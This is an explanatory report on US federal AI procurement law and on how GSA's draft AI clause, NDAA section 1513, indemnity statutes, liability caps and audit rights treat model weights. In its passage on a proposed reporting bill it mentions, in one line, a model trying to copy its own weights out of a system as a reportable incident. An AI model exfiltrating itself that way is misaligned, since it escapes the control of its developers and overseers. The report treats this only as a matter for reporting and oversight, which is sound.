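GSA published the first version of its AI clause on March 6, 2026, with the advance notice of Refresh 31, a routine update to its schedule contracts. Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026) reported that industry had until March 20 to comment. The clause, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was to go into every GSA solicitation and contract for AI capabilities.

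#### The licence and its precedence over vendor terms

Under the GSA's draft clause, the contractor would have granted the government an irrevocable licence to use the AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. The system also "must not refuse" a request because of the company's discretionary policies. The law firm Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* calls this provision "clearly written in response to" the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The timing fits, since the draft's heading is dated February 2026, the month President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

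The draft mentions model weights only once, to state that the ban on refusals does not require a company to retrain its model or alter the weights. A developer could have complied by changing the filters and instructions around the model.

The licence allowed a broad range of purposes but much narrower access. The government could operate the system through "agreed-upon methods", and the developer kept ownership of the system and its base models. An agency that had agreed to use an API could not have demanded a copy of the weights on the ground that its purpose was lawful.

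The clause would have prevailed over any conflicting terms of the contractor or of any company behind it, because GSA put the clause in the schedule of supplies and services, which ranks highest among the documents in a GSA commercial contract. OpenAI's ban on reverse engineering does not conflict with the clause, so the ban would probably have stayed in force.

The draft gave the government full ownership of all outputs, which would have weakened a vendor's ban on using the model's answers to train a competitor. An agency could have argued that, as the owner, it could give the outputs to anyone, including a rival developer that wanted millions of answers for training. The rival could then have built an imitation of the model, even though the government would not have received any weights. GSA kept government ownership of outputs in its later version, so an agency could make the same argument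 under that version.

#### What the contractor had to protect

The draft required "reasonable" safeguards for Government Data, which it defined as what the government puts into the system and what comes out. The contractor had to keep this data separate from other customers' data, restrict its own staff's access, and delete the data when the contract ended. It had to report a confirmed or suspected security incident within 72 hours to the contracting officer and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). None of the data-handling duties applied directly to base weights, because they are neither inputs nor outputs.

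The draft treated customised models differently. The government would own any "Custom Development", including changes made to a model by training or fine-tuning it specifically for the government. The contractor would have to reserve such models for the government's exclusive use, treat them as the government's confidential information, and delete them when the contract ended. A developer would therefore have had to protect the weights of these models on the government's behalf.

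Government ownership goes further than defense data rights, under which the developer normally keeps title. If the GSA draft had governed the model fine-tuned on aircraft maintenance records, the government would have owned the result of the fine-tuning, and the developer could not have used it for anyone else without written permission. The definition excluded the developer's existing intellectual property, so the developer would still have owned the base weights. But the draft had no rule for dividing a single file that combined the base weights with the result of the fine-tuning.

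The government promised little in return. It could not disclose confidential documentation and information from the contractor unless the law specifically required it. That promise was in the paragraph on compliance documents, so it probably would not have covered a weights file. The draft also had no security standard for the agency's own systems.

### The objections and the June proposal

Industry objected at once, mainly to the clause's broad scope, its ban on foreign components, its unlimited licence, and GSA's use of informal rulemaking (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). GSA extended the comment period to April 3 and dropped the clause from Refresh 31. On June 17 it published a much-revised version in the Federal Register. The table follows Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins's comparison of the two texts.

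| Subject | Draft of March 6 | Proposal of June 17 |
|---|---|---|
| When the clause applies | The contractor provides or uses AI | A large language model processes government data, unless it is part of a common commercial product or incidental to the contract |
| Which contracts | GSA schedule contracts | All GSA-administered contracts |
| Government's licence | Any lawful government purpose | The purposes and scope of work in the contract or order |
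| Refusals | No refusals based on company policy | No such rule |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Contractors must "maximize" American models; some incidental foreign components allowed |
| Political neutrality | Commercial efforts | The contractor must ensure it |
| Changes for one order | The parties could revise several paragraphs by agreement | The contracting officer must authorise changes in writing |

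GSA also changed the clause's title, which referred to safeguarding "Artificial Intelligence Systems" in the March draft and now refers to data within large language model systems. The law firm Venable's alert *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) describes obligations on data protection, intellectual property and ethical AI for contractors that process government data, but no obligation to protect the developer's model.

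The new licence gives the government an even weaker claim to the weights. According to Pullin and colleagues, it covers only the commercially available features that the contract requires. A developer that never sells copies of its weights could argue that a copy is not a commercially available feature.

#### Trade secrets and ownership of the weights

On request, the contractor must give the government documentation that includes the model's "decision-making processes, logic, and operational parameters". This probably does not include the weights, since the paragraph asks for existing commercial documentation and "operational parameters" more naturally means settings. But "parameters" can also mean weights, so an official could in theory read this as a request for them. The June version also has an exception for trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract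 Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), and a developer that had kept its weights secret would have a strong claim to it. The exception lets a company decline to hand something over, but does not oblige anyone to protect a copy that the government already has.

GSA also added a category called Background Data, which stays the contractor's property in its original form. ACT (2026), a trade association for software developers, welcomed this, saying that companies keep the intellectual property in the weights they develop "prior to and independent from" government contracts.

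Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), from an association of companies that sell to the government, points out that Background Data must be "pre-existing". The definition therefore omits material that a contractor develops after award with its own money. Developers release new models every few months, so an agency that signed in October could by March be using weights that did not exist at signing. GSA probably did not mean to claim a developer's next commercial model, and other parts of the clause exclude independently developed material. GSA could remove the doubt by adding such material to the definition, as the association asked.

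The association also objects that the contractor's rights in "improvements" to government data, and in works derived from that data, would transfer automatically to the government. It fears this could include general improvements to a model that were merely informed by the model's work on government data. The risk seems small for a developer that follows the clause, because the clause forbids using government data to train or improve its models. The ban on using feedback that includes government data is a more practical worry. The Coalition says a contractor that discovered a defect through automatic error reports could not use them to fix its commercial product.

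#### A theft that leaves government data alone

The June wording on incidents may unintentionally cover weight theft. The contractor must report, within 72 hours of discovery, any security incident "affecting any contractors, including Third-party entities, handling Government Data". Read literally, this includes incidents that affect a company handling government data even if the data itself is unaffected. If thieves copied OpenAI's weights but not its customers' files, a contractor supplying ChatGPT under the clause would arguably have to report the theft.

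The duty to preserve evidence is narrower. The contractor must keep logs and disk copies for at least 90 days, but only after an incident "involving Government Data". If only the weights were stolen, an agency could receive a prompt report of the break-in while the contractor was free to delete the evidence. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement asked GSA to define AI incidents separately from ordinary ones. GSA could explicitly include weight theft in that definition and extend the evidence rule to it.

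#### Decommissioning costs

The only payment the March draft expressly requires from the contractor is for decommissioning costs, which also have nothing to do with weights. If the government ended the contract because the model broke GSA's rules on truthfulness and political neutrality, the contractor would owe the reasonable cost of taking the system out of service. The June version requires the contracting officer to cap that cost at a percentage of the contract's value, so a 10% cap on a $500,000 order would limit it to $50,000.

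The contractor must also receive written notice and have a chance to fix the problem before it owes anything. The Coalition complains that bidders cannot price the risk because the clause sets no deadline for the fix and leaves the percentage blank.

### Flow-down to the developers

Most agencies buy a model from someone other than the company that trained it, so the clause applies to developers mainly through flow-down. The March draft made the main contractor responsible for the compliance of every "service provider" behind it. The June version replaces that category with four roles: developer, system operator, system integrator and service provider. Each role has its own supplementary clause, numbered 552.239-7001-1 to 552.239-7001-4, which the main contractor passes on.

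The main contractor may instead obtain a written statement from each of those companies that it has met the requirements. On a ChatGPT order through Carahsoft, for example, Carahsoft would be the main contractor, and OpenAI would probably be both the developer and the operator. Carahsoft would need OpenAI either to sign the supplementary clauses or to provide the statement.

Contractors doubt that developers would agree. According to the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, the main model companies use standard terms that they do not negotiate, and they do not issue compliance statements to each customer. The Coalition asks GSA to accept published evidence, such as independent security certificates. Alternatively, GSA could negotiate one set of terms with each leading developer and give contractors a list of approved suppliers. That would suit a developer with weights to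 protect, because it could ask GSA for protection once instead of asking each reseller.

The Business Software Alliance (2026) objects that its members cannot "flow up" requirements to model developers. It wants GSA to limit the clause to the developers, since most of the duties concern things only they control. Its members include OpenAI, so the objection doesn't come only from companies that resell other firms' models.

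The Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers that publish their weights (PSC 2026). This is probably because a contractor can download such a model under a public licence without dealing with the developer, so there is nobody to sign the clause. Pullin and colleagues similarly warn that some providers may not know they are supporting a federal contract.

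The rules on foreign components add a burden for contractors that use open models. The Business Software Alliance says that developers routinely fine-tune or shrink existing open models, and that the documentation often omits the original source. Traces of the original model may remain in the weights, so a contractor might have to analyse them to find out where a model came from, and still get no definite answer. This analysis would be meant to protect the government from foreign influence rather than the developer from theft.

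Flow-down passes duties in one direction only, from the main contractor to its subcontractors. A cloud company that operates the model would have to protect the agency's prompts and any model customised for the agency. Its duties toward the base weights on the same server would depend on its private contract with the developer. The agency has no duty to protect the weights, so the main contractor has no such protection to pass on to the developer. A developer that wants that protection has to obtain it directly from the agency or make the main contractor promise to negotiate for it.

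### Where the GSA clause stands

GSA's official notice of June 17, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), requests comments before GSA takes "future action". GSA mentions a formal regulation or a deviation as possibilities. A deviation would let it use the clause without completing the formal rulemaking process. GSA planned a public listening session for July 14, and comments closed on August 3.

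The clause still appears to be a proposal. Pullin and colleagues expected GSA to add it to existing schedule contracts through Refresh 32, using a single modification for all of them. An agency and a seller could agree to it sooner in an individual contract. The "AI terms and conditions" in GSA's September 2026 agreement with OpenAI may be an example.

### Section 1513 and the duty to secure weights

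Congress has gone further than GSA or the existing defense clauses. In section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, enacted on December 18, 2025, it told the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI systems it acquires. According to the copy in the AGORA database of AI laws, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the definition of covered technology includes "numerical parameters (including model weights)", source code, training data and the methods used to develop the system.

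The framework must address the theft or unintended exposure of AI systems, along with tampering, supply-chain risks and insider threats. Security must be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering would cause. The department must give priority to the most capable systems, which are likely to attract the most skilled attackers. The strictest requirements must provide protection "similar to" that of national security systems, which the government uses for work such as intelligence and military command. That is a much higher standard than NIST's requirements for ordinary controlled information.

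Congress wanted to limit the burden of the requirements. The department must build on NIST's publications and on its own Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a programme for checking contractors' security. It must also weigh the benefit of better protection against the harm of slowing AI development. A developer that considered a requirement excessive could cite that language in its comments to the department.

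Security duties would apply to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts covered AI under "a contract or other agreement" with the department. That wording is broad enough to cover prototype agreements and cloud companies that hold other firms' weights. But Congress told the department to amend DFARS "or take other similar action" to impose the duties, and a DFARS amendment alone would not change a prototype agreement. To apply the duties to the 2025 agreements, the department would have to write them into those agreements or into its templates for such agreements.

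It is less clear whether the department "acquires" a system when it only pays for access through an API. A narrow reading would exclude the developer's own servers, which hold the original weights. The definition includes components involved in developing a system, which suggests a broader reading. The department could settle the question in the framework.

Even a complete framework would protect the department first, since its stated purpose is to reduce risks to the department from using AI. The framework must cover risks from the department's own workforce, which would help a developer whose weights were at a government-run site. But only companies would have contractual duties, so section 1513 would not itself give the developer a claim if a military administrator copied the weights.

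#### What the department has done since

The act set no deadline for the framework or the DFARS amendment. The only deadline in section 1513 was June 16, 2026, for the department to update the congressional defense committees on its progress. The department does not appear to have published that update, a framework or a draft clause. The update did not have to be public, so the work may be further along than it looks.

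Two related sections of the same act may affect weights sooner. Section 1512 required a department-wide policy on AI security within 180 days and a report by August 31, 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). Section 6601 requires the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states, according to Lawfare. Guidance does not bind a contractor, though a negotiator could copy it into a contract as the required standard.

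#### Proposals for fiscal 2027

The proposals for the fiscal 2027 act most relevant to weights concern reporting. A subcommittee draft from the House Armed Services Committee lists a Defense Department programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and a framework for deploying models quickly. Congress may change or drop either provision before it passes the act.

In June 2026 Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a more specific bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. It would require the department to put a reporting clause in its agreements with companies that supply frontier models. New agreements would need the clause from 30 days after enactment, and the department would have to add it to existing ones within 90 days. Senators often attach such bills to the annual defense act.

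Reportable incidents under the bill would include theft of model weights, unauthorised access to them, attempts by a model to copy its own weights out of a system, and credible evidence of attempted theft or of serious weaknesses that could allow theft. The company would have to make a first report within 72 hours of discovery and state whether anyone had accessed or taken the weights. The present defense clause applies only if the weights are on a system with government information, but the bill has no such condition. A theft from a developer's commercial servers would therefore count if the department used the model.

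The department would have to protect trade secrets in the reports and notify the armed services committees within seven days. It would also have to notify the committees within seven days if it discovered an incident itself, for example at a government site that held a developer's weights. The reporting section does not require the department to tell the developer.

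## Indemnities and caps on liability

The security clauses assign duties to protect information and report incidents, but they do not specify who pays if someone copies the weights. A developer would like the agency that holds a copy to promise to cover the loss, but federal officials can almost never make that promise. The vendor's terms limit what either side can recover to roughly the purchase price.

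### Why an agency cannot promise to cover the loss

The Anti-Deficiency Act, 31 U.S.C. 1341, bars federal officials from committing more money than Congress has appropriated, or committing money before Congress appropriates it, unless another law allows them to. Officials who break the Act face discipline, and a knowing and wilful violation is a crime. The Act restricts the officials themselves, so it applies to prototype agreements as well as ordinary contracts.

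An open-ended indemnity violates the Antideficiency Act as soon as an official signs it. Suppose an office with $2 million to spend on AI promises to cover "any loss" if someone copies a developer's weights from its servers. The loss could be hundreds of millions of dollars, so the office has committed money it doesn't have, even if no theft happens. A promise to pay up to $300,000, with that sum set aside, would ordinarily be lawful. That amount might cover an investigation, but an office is unlikely to set aside enough to cover the value of a frontier model.

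A developer can't rely on an unwritten understanding that the government will indemnify it. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), chemical companies that had made Agent Orange for the military and paid to settle veterans' claims argued that the government had implicitly promised to reimburse them. The Supreme Court disagreed, partly because the Anti-Deficiency Act would have barred such an open-ended promise.

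Vendors' standard terms often contain open-ended indemnities, particularly in information technology, according to the Federal Register (2013). The law firm Jackson Kelly's *Interim Rule Addressing Open-Ended Indemnity and Unauthorized Obligations Is Now Final* describes how an agency could easily accept one when an employee with a government purchase card signs up for an online service and agrees to hold the provider harmless for damage to third parties. That agreement could commit the agency to pay more than its whole appropriation.

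A standard clause, FAR 52.232-39, *Unenforceability of Unauthorized Obligations* (2013), makes these indemnities unenforceable against the government. GSA's version, *Unenforceability of Unauthorized Obligations* (2018), also covers future fees, penalties, interest and legal costs. GSA repeats the rule in paragraph (u) of the commercial clause in its acquisition manual (GSAM), *Contract Terms and Conditions* (2023). Under that paragraph, clicking "I agree" does not bind the government to the indemnity, and the term is removed from the vendor's agreement. The paragraph exempts payments that a statute expressly authorises and agency rules specifically allow.

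The Act does not excuse an agency that breaks its contract. If an agency promised to keep the weights on one named server and then copied them to another, the developer could claim damages. A permanent appropriation called the Judgment Fund pays court judgments against the United States. A precise custody duty may therefore be worth more to a developer than an unenforceable indemnity, although a liability cap could still limit the damages.

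### Two laws that allow an indemnity

Congress has made exceptions for dangerous defense work. The table compares the two main ones, using totals from GAO's *Defense Contracting* (2024) for fiscal years 2008 to 2022.

| | Public Law 85-804 | 10 U.S.C. 3861 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Contracts that facilitate the national defense | Defense research or development contracts |
| Risk covered | One that the contract defines as unusually hazardous or nuclear | One that the contract defines as unusually hazardous |
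| Link to the work | The loss results from the defined risk | The loss results from the defined risk and arises from direct performance of the contract |
| Insurance | The government pays only what insurance does not | The government pays only what insurance does not |
| Requests on record | About 314 | About 34 |

Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets the president authorise agencies to make or amend contracts without regard to other contracting laws when this would facilitate the national defense. A 1971 executive order let indemnities under the law exceed appropriated funds, so the government's liability is potentially unlimited. The secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force each decide on requests to their own service. For several smaller defense agencies, requests above $75,000 go to the under secretary for acquisition. The office that signed the 2025 AI agreements is not part of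 any of these services, so a request from one of the four developers would probably go to the under secretary too.

The approving official must weigh the availability, cost and terms of private insurance, according to LaPlante (2022), a report to Congress from the then under secretary. A developer would therefore have to show which insurance it had and why it needed more. Officials told GAO that a decision takes an estimated three to six months at the Missile Defense Agency and eight months to a year at the Air Force.

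Section 3861 has a narrower test, which limits the indemnity to losses that arise "out of the direct performance of the contract" (Civic Source's copy of the statute, *Section 3861*). If someone copied a model from the developer's ordinary commercial servers, the loss would probably fall outside that limit, even if the Defense Department was a customer. The department's rule on these indemnities, *Indemnification under research and development contracts*, also requires officials to define the specific risk clearly and submit the definition for approval.

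Both laws refer to contracts, so they may not cover a prototype agreement, which is legally an "other transaction". The negotiators would need a legal opinion before copying an indemnity into the agreement.

#### How officials have applied the tests

Requests for indemnity are rare, and officials nearly always approve them. LaPlante counted 63 decisions between October 2018 and April 2022, 59 of them approvals. GAO counted about 348 requests over 15 years, and none of the offices it asked had paid a claim under either indemnity law. But most of these requests involved rockets, missiles or nuclear work, so the approval rate is weak evidence of an AI developer's chances.

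The Navy turned down two requests for indemnification on missiles because it saw no unusually hazardous or nuclear risk and believed the contractors could buy adequate insurance for at least one of the missiles. It agreed to indemnify them after long negotiations. An AI developer seeking indemnification should expect the same two objections.

Neither law defines "unusually hazardous". In 2021 Congress wrote a definition, for reporting purposes only, that lists burning, explosion, impact and the release of toxic materials in connection with products such as hypersonic weapons. It also covers any product whose contract defines a risk as unusually hazardous. A developer could use that flexibility to argue that model theft qualifies, because a stolen frontier model might help attackers do damage that no insurer would cover. An official could reply that theft is a crime that any company with valuable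 secrets faces. Contractors told GAO that they doubted the department would indemnify cybersecurity risks or emerging technologies.

#### What an indemnity would pay for

Even an approved indemnity would cover little of the developer's own loss. The standard clause, the FAR's *Indemnification Under Public Law 85-804* (1984), covers loss of, damage to, or loss of use of the contractor's property, "excluding loss of profit". Copying the weights leaves the developer's original intact, so the government could argue that the developer has lost no property. The developer's real loss is future profit, which the clause excludes. The clause is much more useful for covering claims by outsiders.

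The standard clause is fairly favorable to contractors when insiders steal. If a contractor's principal officials, such as its directors or the head of a plant, commit wilful misconduct, the contractor loses cover for government claims against it and for damage to its own property. A system administrator who sold a copy of the weights would not be a principal official, so the contractor would keep its cover.

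The Navy considered the standard wording too lenient, and three of the four contractors in its missile negotiations accepted stricter terms. One added term excludes losses that result directly from fraud or wilful misconduct by an employee at any level, so it would exclude losses from the administrator's theft. Air Force lawyers told GAO that excluding misconduct by junior staff could defeat the purpose of an indemnity.

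The Navy agreed with the fourth contractor to share losses from misconduct by operating officials that insurance did not fully cover. The contractor pays the first $1 million of each loss, the Navy pays up to $1 billion, and the contractor pays anything above that. A similar split could apply to outsiders' claims over stolen weights, and it would give whoever held the weights a reason to guard them.

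#### Whether any AI developer has one

No AI developer is publicly known to have sought or received an indemnity under either law, but the evidence is thin. GAO's data end in 2022, three years before the frontier-model agreements, and the Defense Department keeps no central record. In 1998, Congress repealed the requirement to report these indemnities. Only the Navy could give GAO any figures on classified requests, and much of the 2025 agreements is still redacted.

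After a theft, a developer could also ask the department to amend its contract under Public Law 85-804. The department may do so, within available funds, if an authorised official decides that the amendment would facilitate the national defense. Because this relief is discretionary, a developer could not count on it when planning.

### The clause numbers after the FAR rewrite

The law firm Schwabe's *FAR Revisions for Extraordinary Contractual Actions and the SAFETY Act* reports that the July 2025 rewrite of FAR Part 50 kept all the part's clauses and mostly simplified the language around them. The main indemnity clause is still numbered 52.250-1, but older guides may cite text that has changed.

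Part 12, on commercial purchases, changed more. The law firm Crowell's *FAR Part 12 Crosswalk*, which compares the old and new text, shows section 12.216, on unenforceable vendor terms, as deleted, and the new list of headings has no obvious replacement. Defense contracting officers have used the new Part 12 since February 1, 2026, under the Department of War's *Class Deviation*. The Anti-Deficiency Act still applies to them, but a careful buyer would check that the order still contains a clause that strikes out indemnities.

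On June 23, 2026, the FAR Council, which writes the regulation, proposed making many of the changes permanent. The list of parts covered by the proposals in Redstone GCI's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Changes Are Out for Public Comments* (2026) does not include Parts 12, 32 or 50, which govern most of the clauses in this area. Clause numbers could still change, because the council asked for views on renumbering the FAR's standard clauses, according to ExecutiveGov. The law firm Wiley expected final rules to take effect in 2026, according to its alert *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). Contracts that cite a clause by title and date as well as number will be easier to interpret later.

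### Limits that protect the seller

Under paragraph (p) of FAR 52.212-4, the government's commercial contract terms, a seller is not liable to the government for consequential damages from defects or deficiencies in items the government has accepted, unless an express warranty provides otherwise. GSA's version of the clause replaces several other paragraphs but keeps this one.

Paragraph (p) may not apply to stolen weights. If thieves broke into a developer's servers, and a customer agency stopped using the chatbot for a month and paid for a substitute, the agency could argue that the break-in was not a defect in the service it accepted. Vendors therefore add broader liability limits to their contracts.

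In comments on a rule that GSA issued in 2018, companies listed limitations of liability among the vendor terms they worried GSA would override, according to GovInfo, the government's publishing site. GSA's current order of precedence places the vendor's agreement above paragraph (p), so the vendor's broader limit should prevail. The schedule of supplies and services ranks above both, so a contracting officer who wanted a higher limit for exposure of model weights could write it there.

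OpenAI's older federal terms allow claims for lost profits and other indirect losses when the customer misuses the model. They also let either side claim these losses if the other breaches confidentiality, and let the agency claim them if OpenAI breaches its security promises. None of these exceptions lifts the separate twelve-month cap.

Gross negligence and wilful misconduct lift the cap, so the parties would argue over how careless the custodian had been. An administrator who fell for a convincing phishing email was probably negligent but not grossly so. If managers had ignored repeated warnings that the server holding the weights was open to the internet, the developer would have a much stronger case for gross negligence.

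A custodian might also invoke the agreement's clause on events beyond a party's reasonable control, which lists "governmental action" and terrorism among its examples. Theft by a foreign intelligence service arguably qualifies. The developer would answer that a custodian's job is to prevent theft, and that "governmental action" more naturally means an official order.

#### The cap in figures

As an illustration, the figures below apply the twelve-month cap in OpenAI's older GSA terms to a $1 offer and to the company's defense prototype agreement. No public document shows that the prototype agreement uses this cap, and the actual limit may be in a redacted passage. The last column compares the cap with a training cost of $100 million, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than that.

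| Purchase | Fees paid in the previous twelve months | Most that either side could owe | Share of $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agency's $1 offer | $1 | $1 | 0.000001% |
| Prototype agreement, all paid within the year | $1,999,999 | $1,999,999 | 2% |
| Prototype agreement, paid evenly over two years, theft at the end | About $1 million | About $1 million | 1% |
| Prototype agreement, nothing paid yet | $0 | $0 | 0% |

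The prototype figure comes from HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, which still showed about $2 million obligated in March 2026. The cap is based on payments in the twelve months before the event, so if the government paid nothing in the year before a theft, OpenAI's cap would be zero, even if the government had paid the full amount earlier.

OpenAI put its annual recurring revenue at about $10 billion in June 2025, the month it signed the prototype agreement. At that rate, the company brought in revenue of $1,999,999 in less than two hours.

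Training cost is only a rough guide to the loss. It may overstate the loss, because OpenAI would keep its own copy and could go on selling the model, or understate it, because it leaves out research, staff and the profit from a lead over competitors. In either case, the cap would be tiny compared with the loss.

The cap limits the agency's claims too. If an agency on the $1 offer spent $400,000 investigating whether intruders at OpenAI had read its prompts, it could recover at most $1 unless it proved gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Percentage discounts have replaced some of the nominal prices, and they raise the cap because agencies on them pay for what they use. An agency that spent $3 million in a year would have a $3 million cap under the same wording.

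### Harm to outsiders

Suppose criminals copy a model's weights from a government site, train away its safeguards, and use it to write software that locks a hospital's computers. The hospital has no contract with the developer or the agency, so the liability caps in their contract do not limit its claim, but that contract gives it no right to sue.

The hospital would have to sue for negligence and prove that the criminals used this model, that a particular custodian had lost it, and that the custodian's carelessness made the theft possible. Courts are often reluctant to hold a company responsible for what criminals later do. A claim against the government would also have to overcome the legal limits on suing it.

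Whichever defendant the hospital sued would have trouble passing on the cost. OpenAI's intellectual-property indemnity would not cover an agency for the hospital's claim, and the Anti-Deficiency Act would prevent the agency from indemnifying the developer. If the agency had broken a promise about custody, the developer could claim for that, up to any cap. The published terms do not otherwise allocate the loss, so it would stay with the defendant the hospital held liable, or with the hospital.

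A Public Law 85-804 indemnity would fit this case better than it fits the developer's own loss. The standard clause covers outsiders' claims for death, injury, and damage to or loss of use of property, including reasonable legal costs. Locked hospital computers could count as loss of use, but leaked patient records might not. Before the government pays, the agency head must decide that the amount is just and reasonable.

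The indemnity also continues after the contract ends, which matters because criminals could misuse stolen weights years later. GAO cites a case under a different indemnity in which a court in 2023 ordered the government to reimburse companies for cleanup costs arising from Second World War aviation-fuel contracts. If a cloud company or integrator held the weights, the main contractor would need the contracting officer's written approval to extend the indemnity to that company.

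#### Insurance

Insurance is the usual way to cover claims by outsiders, but it may not work well for a classified deployment. Insurers told GAO they do not expect to cover classified work, because they cannot see enough to assess the risk or settle a claim. Most are multinational and have little interest in getting security clearances. GAO studied aviation insurance, which covers missiles and satellites, but an insurer of an AI model on a classified network would face the same lack of information.

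Cyber insurance would fit the risk more closely. Policies commonly pay for investigating a break-in and for some claims by customers and others. But they often exclude the value of stolen trade secrets, and many exclude attacks by foreign states, which are among the most likely to steal a frontier model.

NASA's Space Launch System is one model for sharing the risk. All six main contractors used the same small group of insurers, who wanted to withdraw because one accident could have triggered claims under every policy. NASA, the contractors and the insurers agreed on a single policy for the whole project, and NASA indemnified the risk above that policy's limits. A developer, its cloud host and an integrator could likewise share a policy for one deployment, which would also reduce arguments over which of them had lost the weights. The government would still need statutory authority to cover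 anything beyond the policy.

#### The government contractor defense

A developer facing a lawsuit might also use the government contractor defense. The Supreme Court set out the test in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), a case about a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash because, his father claimed, the escape hatch was badly designed. A contractor escapes liability for a design defect in military equipment if it can show three things:

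1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The contractor warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

For a standard chatbot on the developer's own servers, the government contractor defense would probably fail at the first step, because the developer designed the security itself. A promise of "reasonable" safeguards is too vague to count as a precise specification. The developer would have a better argument if the Defense Department had prescribed how to store and encrypt the weights, as it might in the framework that section 1513 requires. Courts have disagreed about whether the defense extends beyond military equipment, so it is uncertain whether it would cover a security service.

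Detailed security requirements cost money to follow, but they could therefore help a developer in court. They could also leave the hospital worse off. The Supreme Court based the defense partly on the government's immunity from claims over its policy choices, so if the developer escaped liability by following the government's specification, the hospital might be unable to sue the government over that specification either.

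## Audit and inspection rights in both directions

To get past a liability cap by proving gross negligence, a developer would need to know who opened the weight files and which warnings the custodian ignored. The custodian keeps the records of this, and without an audit right the developer may see them only through a lawsuit, if at all. An agency has the same problem when its data is on the developer's servers. Federal contracts give the government several ways to inspect a company's systems but give companies very few ways to inspect the government's.

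### What the government may inspect

| Right | What officials may see | Trigger | Does it reach the systems that store the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comptroller General clause, 10 U.S.C. 4022(c) | Records of the developer and of others who help perform the agreement | None | Probably their logs and reports, but not the machines |
| DFARS 252.204-7012 | Information and equipment needed for a forensic analysis | A cyber incident involving controlled defense information, then a request | Only if the incident involves those systems |
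| DFARS 252.239-7010 | Government data, the staff involved, and any site that holds the data | An audit, investigation or inspection that the law allows | The building, if government data is there too |
| GSA drafts, documents | Existing commercial documentation | A request | No |
| GSA drafts, testing | The model's answers to the government's test questions | None | Not under the March draft; arguably under the June one |

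#### The congressional auditor

The U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* requires any prototype agreement that provides for total payments above $5 million to let the Comptroller General, the head of GAO, examine the parties' records. The right also covers any entity that "participates in the performance of the agreement", which should include a cloud company that runs the model.

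The four 2025 agreements exceed the $5 million threshold if it applies to their ceilings, but not if it applies only to the money committed at award. The ceiling is the more natural measure, because the statute refers to the payments an agreement provides for. The statute also requires a senior contracting official to approve in writing any prototype project expected to cost between $100 million and $500 million. If an official signed such an approval for these awards, the department could hardly argue that they fall below $5 million.

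A company is exempt from the requirement if it made no other agreement in the previous year that gave a government body audit access. The subsidiary that signed for OpenAI might claim the exemption if it had no such agreement of its own. If a company's only federal agreements that year were cooperative agreements or other transactions, GAO may examine only the types of record that those agreements opened to the government. The department can also waive the clause in the public interest, but it must first explain its reasons to Congress and the Comptroller General.

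The usual audit clause in federal commercial contracts limits GAO to records "directly pertinent" to the contract. Section 4022 doesn't include that phrase, so GAO could plausibly ask for access logs from the servers that store the weights, or for the developer's reports on past break-ins. A right to examine records might not let GAO test the servers.

GAO reports to Congress, so an alarming finding might lead to a hearing or a new law, but it would not entitle anyone to damages. The right also ends three years after the final payment, and stolen weights could surface later. GAO has warned that these agreements could reduce accountability and transparency.

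#### Inspection under the defense clauses

After an incident under DFARS 252.204-7012, the department can request the disk copies that the contractor must keep, and access to any further information or equipment it needs for a forensic analysis. If intruders reached a server that held both restricted manuals and model weights, the department would have an obvious reason to request access to it.

The department can also inspect before anything goes wrong. A separate clause, long numbered DFARS 252.204-7020, gives its assessors access to a contractor's facilities, systems and staff to check compliance with NIST's security requirements. The assessment covers the systems that handle controlled information, so a developer can keep its base weights out of it by storing them on separate commercial servers.

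The cloud clause gives officials physical access to any contractor site that holds government data. If a data centre keeps an agency's files in one rack and a developer's weights in another, an inspector could enter and examine the locks, cameras and visitor records that protect both. But the inspector's right to see data would cover only the government's files and closely related material.

None of these clauses applies to a prototype agreement unless the negotiators include it. GSA's schedule contracts have an examination clause too, but it mainly covers billing and pricing, and on most AI orders it binds the reseller rather than the developer.

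#### Documents, tests and the name of the host

GSA's draft AI clause would give agencies a right to documents about the model. The June 2026 version expressly exempts proprietary source code, model weights and trade secrets from disclosure, according to Crowell & Moring. An agency could still ask how a developer protects the weights, because the list of documents includes any other information needed to evaluate the model's "performance, risks, and effectiveness". But a developer might claim that its security plans are trade secrets.

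In its March draft, GSA also reserved the right to run automated tests "at any time", using its own benchmarks, on the system government users work with. The contractor would have to supply the tools for these tests. GSA could keep its test questions and methods secret and choose whether to share the results. PolicyRisk's *GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations* (2026), a short summary on a website that tracks federal rules, lists the same testing right in the June version.

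These tests would show how the model behaves, but not who can copy it. They could also create a small security problem for the developer, because someone trying to imitate a model also sends it large numbers of automated queries. The developer would therefore want the agency to say in advance which accounts will run the tests.

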